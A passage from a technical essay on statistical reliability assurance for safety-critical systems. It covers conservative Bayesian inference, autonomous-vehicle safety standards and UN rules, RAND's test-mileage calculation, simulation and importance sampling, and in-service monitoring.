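### Conservative Bayesian inference

The Bayesian calculation above needs a complete prior distribution, which few engineers could defend. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed from around 2010, requires the engineer to state only one belief that the evidence supports. It then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

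Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a protection system will never fail on any demand it meets, perhaps because of a proof that she mostly trusts. She has no opinion about how unreliable the system would be otherwise. It then passes 4,600 realistic tests. With θ = 0.9 and N = 4,600, and with all the remaining doubt placed on a single failure probability p, the probability that the next demand fails is

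(1−θ) p (1−p)^N / [ θ + (1−θ)(1−p)^N ].

The method uses the p that makes this expression largest. If p were high, the tests would almost certainly have revealed a failure, and if it were very low, the next demand would be safe. This worst-case p is about 1 in 4,400, which gives a probability of 8.5 × 10^-6 that the next demand fails. Spreading the doubt over several values of p cannot give a higher probability. If the engineer were only 50% confident at the start, the probability would be 6 × 10^-5.

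This is a useful way to combine a sound reachability proof with sampling, since the proof can justify θ. But the tests have to be able to expose errors in the proof. Tests in a simulator built on the same equations can't reveal errors in those equations, which are usually the main reason to doubt the proof. Tests on the real system avoid this problem.

### How road-vehicle standards treat residual risk

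Car makers face a harder problem than reactor designers, because a driving system acts continuously and nobody can list every situation it will meet. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system misclassifies a reflection as a pedestrian. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, reduce the risk from known ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

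Under the standard, the developer sets the acceptable risk and converts it into a testing target. Suppose the developer accepts at most one crash from false emergency braking in a million hours, and one false braking in 100 leads to a crash. False braking must then occur at most once in 10,000 hours, and 30,000 test hours without false braking would show this at 95% confidence.

Developers can also use sampling to estimate how often unknown scenarios occur. If 50 of 100,000 independently recorded scenarios are each the only one of its type, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next scenario is of a new type is 50/100,000, or 0.05%. This estimate does not measure how dangerous the new scenario would be, and it depends on how finely the developer divides scenarios into types.

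ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies these ideas to machine learning. It requires developers to justify their safety requirements, their training and test data, and any remaining errors, and to keep checking the system in use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address but does not set a number of test miles. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case still holds once vehicles are on the road.

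The United Nations adopted a similar approach on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes rules built around a safety case and a safety management system. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a UN regulation for approving vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires simulation, track tests, tests on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. The session report on GlobalAutoRegs records that the co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on tests with fixed pass marks.

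A calibrated reachable set could therefore support part of such a safety case, for instance the part covering an emergency manoeuvre. The rules don't set a target coverage level, so the developer has to justify the level as well as the result. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), cautions that the regulations are the beginning of an evolving framework and do not definitively validate the technology.

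### Kalra and Paddock's mileage and the answers to it

The reliance on safety cases stems partly from a 2016 calculation. In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-violation rule, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

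Testing the rate of events more common than deaths takes far fewer miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so the corresponding test takes 3.9 million miles. Fleets have also grown, and Waymo announced in 2025 that its driverless cars had passed 100 million miles. Those miles were driven with many software versions in places the company chose, so they are better evidence about its service over several years than about the latest version elsewhere.

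Simulation reduces the testing required by leaving out uneventful miles. Developers estimate from road data how often each kind of scenario occurs, simulate many examples of it, and multiply its frequency by the simulated crash rate. If a car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 miles and the system crashes in one of every 10,000 such cases, cut-ins cause one crash per 100 million miles. About 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash would support, at 95% confidence, a crash rate no higher than one in 10,000 cut-ins.

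Importance sampling reduces the amount of testing further. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments, then weighted the results to correct for this. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. At those rates, 275 million miles of driving would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. The result still depends on the model of human driving and can miss failure modes.

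### What a safety argument adds to a coverage figure

A failure probability computed from samples holds only if the assumptions behind it do. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this, which is to treat the system as failing whenever an assumption is false:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure, if the assumptions hold) + P(some assumption is false).

If sampling gives a risk of 10^-4 and the engineer sees a 1% chance that the simulator is wrong, the total risk is 1.01%. Running a hundred times as many simulations would barely change it. Beyond a certain point, it is better to work on the assumptions than to add more runs.

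The first assumption is the distribution from which the tests are drawn. Engineers should state where it came from, which vehicles or plant supplied the data, and which conditions are missing. For a nuclear test, they can draw faults from a model of the plant, then simulate heat and water flow to find the sensor readings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes both steps in its method. A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate in one condition. If it rains on 5% of drives, 459 random tests contain about 23 in the rain. Even if all 23 succeed, they show at 99% confidence only that the failure rate in rain is below about 18%. Testing rain separately, then weighting the result by how often it rains, would give useful bounds on both the failure rate in rain and the overall rate.

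Independence requires each run to start afresh. Ladkin and Littlewood accept software that keeps some memory during a run, provided that it returns to a defined state before the next one. They note that Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply its random-number generator, so successive runs are not strictly independent. The same concern applies to a neural controller that remembers earlier inputs or learns between runs. Testers must also detect every failure, since an undetected one is counted as a success.

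Simulated tests can add to tests of the real equipment only as far as the simulator is valid. Suppose engineers repeat the EPR's 5,000 equipment tests on the simulator and the results always agree. At 99% confidence, the simulator and the equipment could still disagree on up to 9.2 × 10^-4 of demands. Adding this to the bound of 9.2 × 10^-5 from 50,000 simulated tests gives about 10^-3, which is no better than the bound from the equipment tests alone. To claim a bound of 10^-4, the engineers need other reasons to trust the simulator, such as an analysis showing that its differences from the equipment cannot affect the result.

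Some dependencies are hard to foresee. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who was sure that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A simulator that left out those signals would not have revealed the dependency. Draft guidance to the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes a framework for judging a simulation's credibility.

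Change control determines which evidence still applies after an update. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that testing could rule this out only through another long period without failures. Kalra and Paddock's fleet drives about 1.8 million miles a month, so a company that updates its software monthly could never collect 275 million miles on one version. Developers can rerun simulated tests for every version, but they must justify carrying over any evidence from real driving. That is difficult for a retrained neural network, because a change to its weights can affect its output on every input.

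Monitoring in service can show that an assumption has failed before anyone is hurt, and a calibrated flowpipe is well suited to this. Suppose one run in 10,000 is expected to leave the quadcopter's flowpipe, and the operator raises an alarm if five or more of the next 10,000 runs do. Those runs take 14 hours of flight. If the runs are independent, the probability of an alarm is 0.4% when the expected rate is correct and 97% when the true rate is ten times higher. After an alarm, the operator can restrict flights to milder conditions while engineers find out what has changed.
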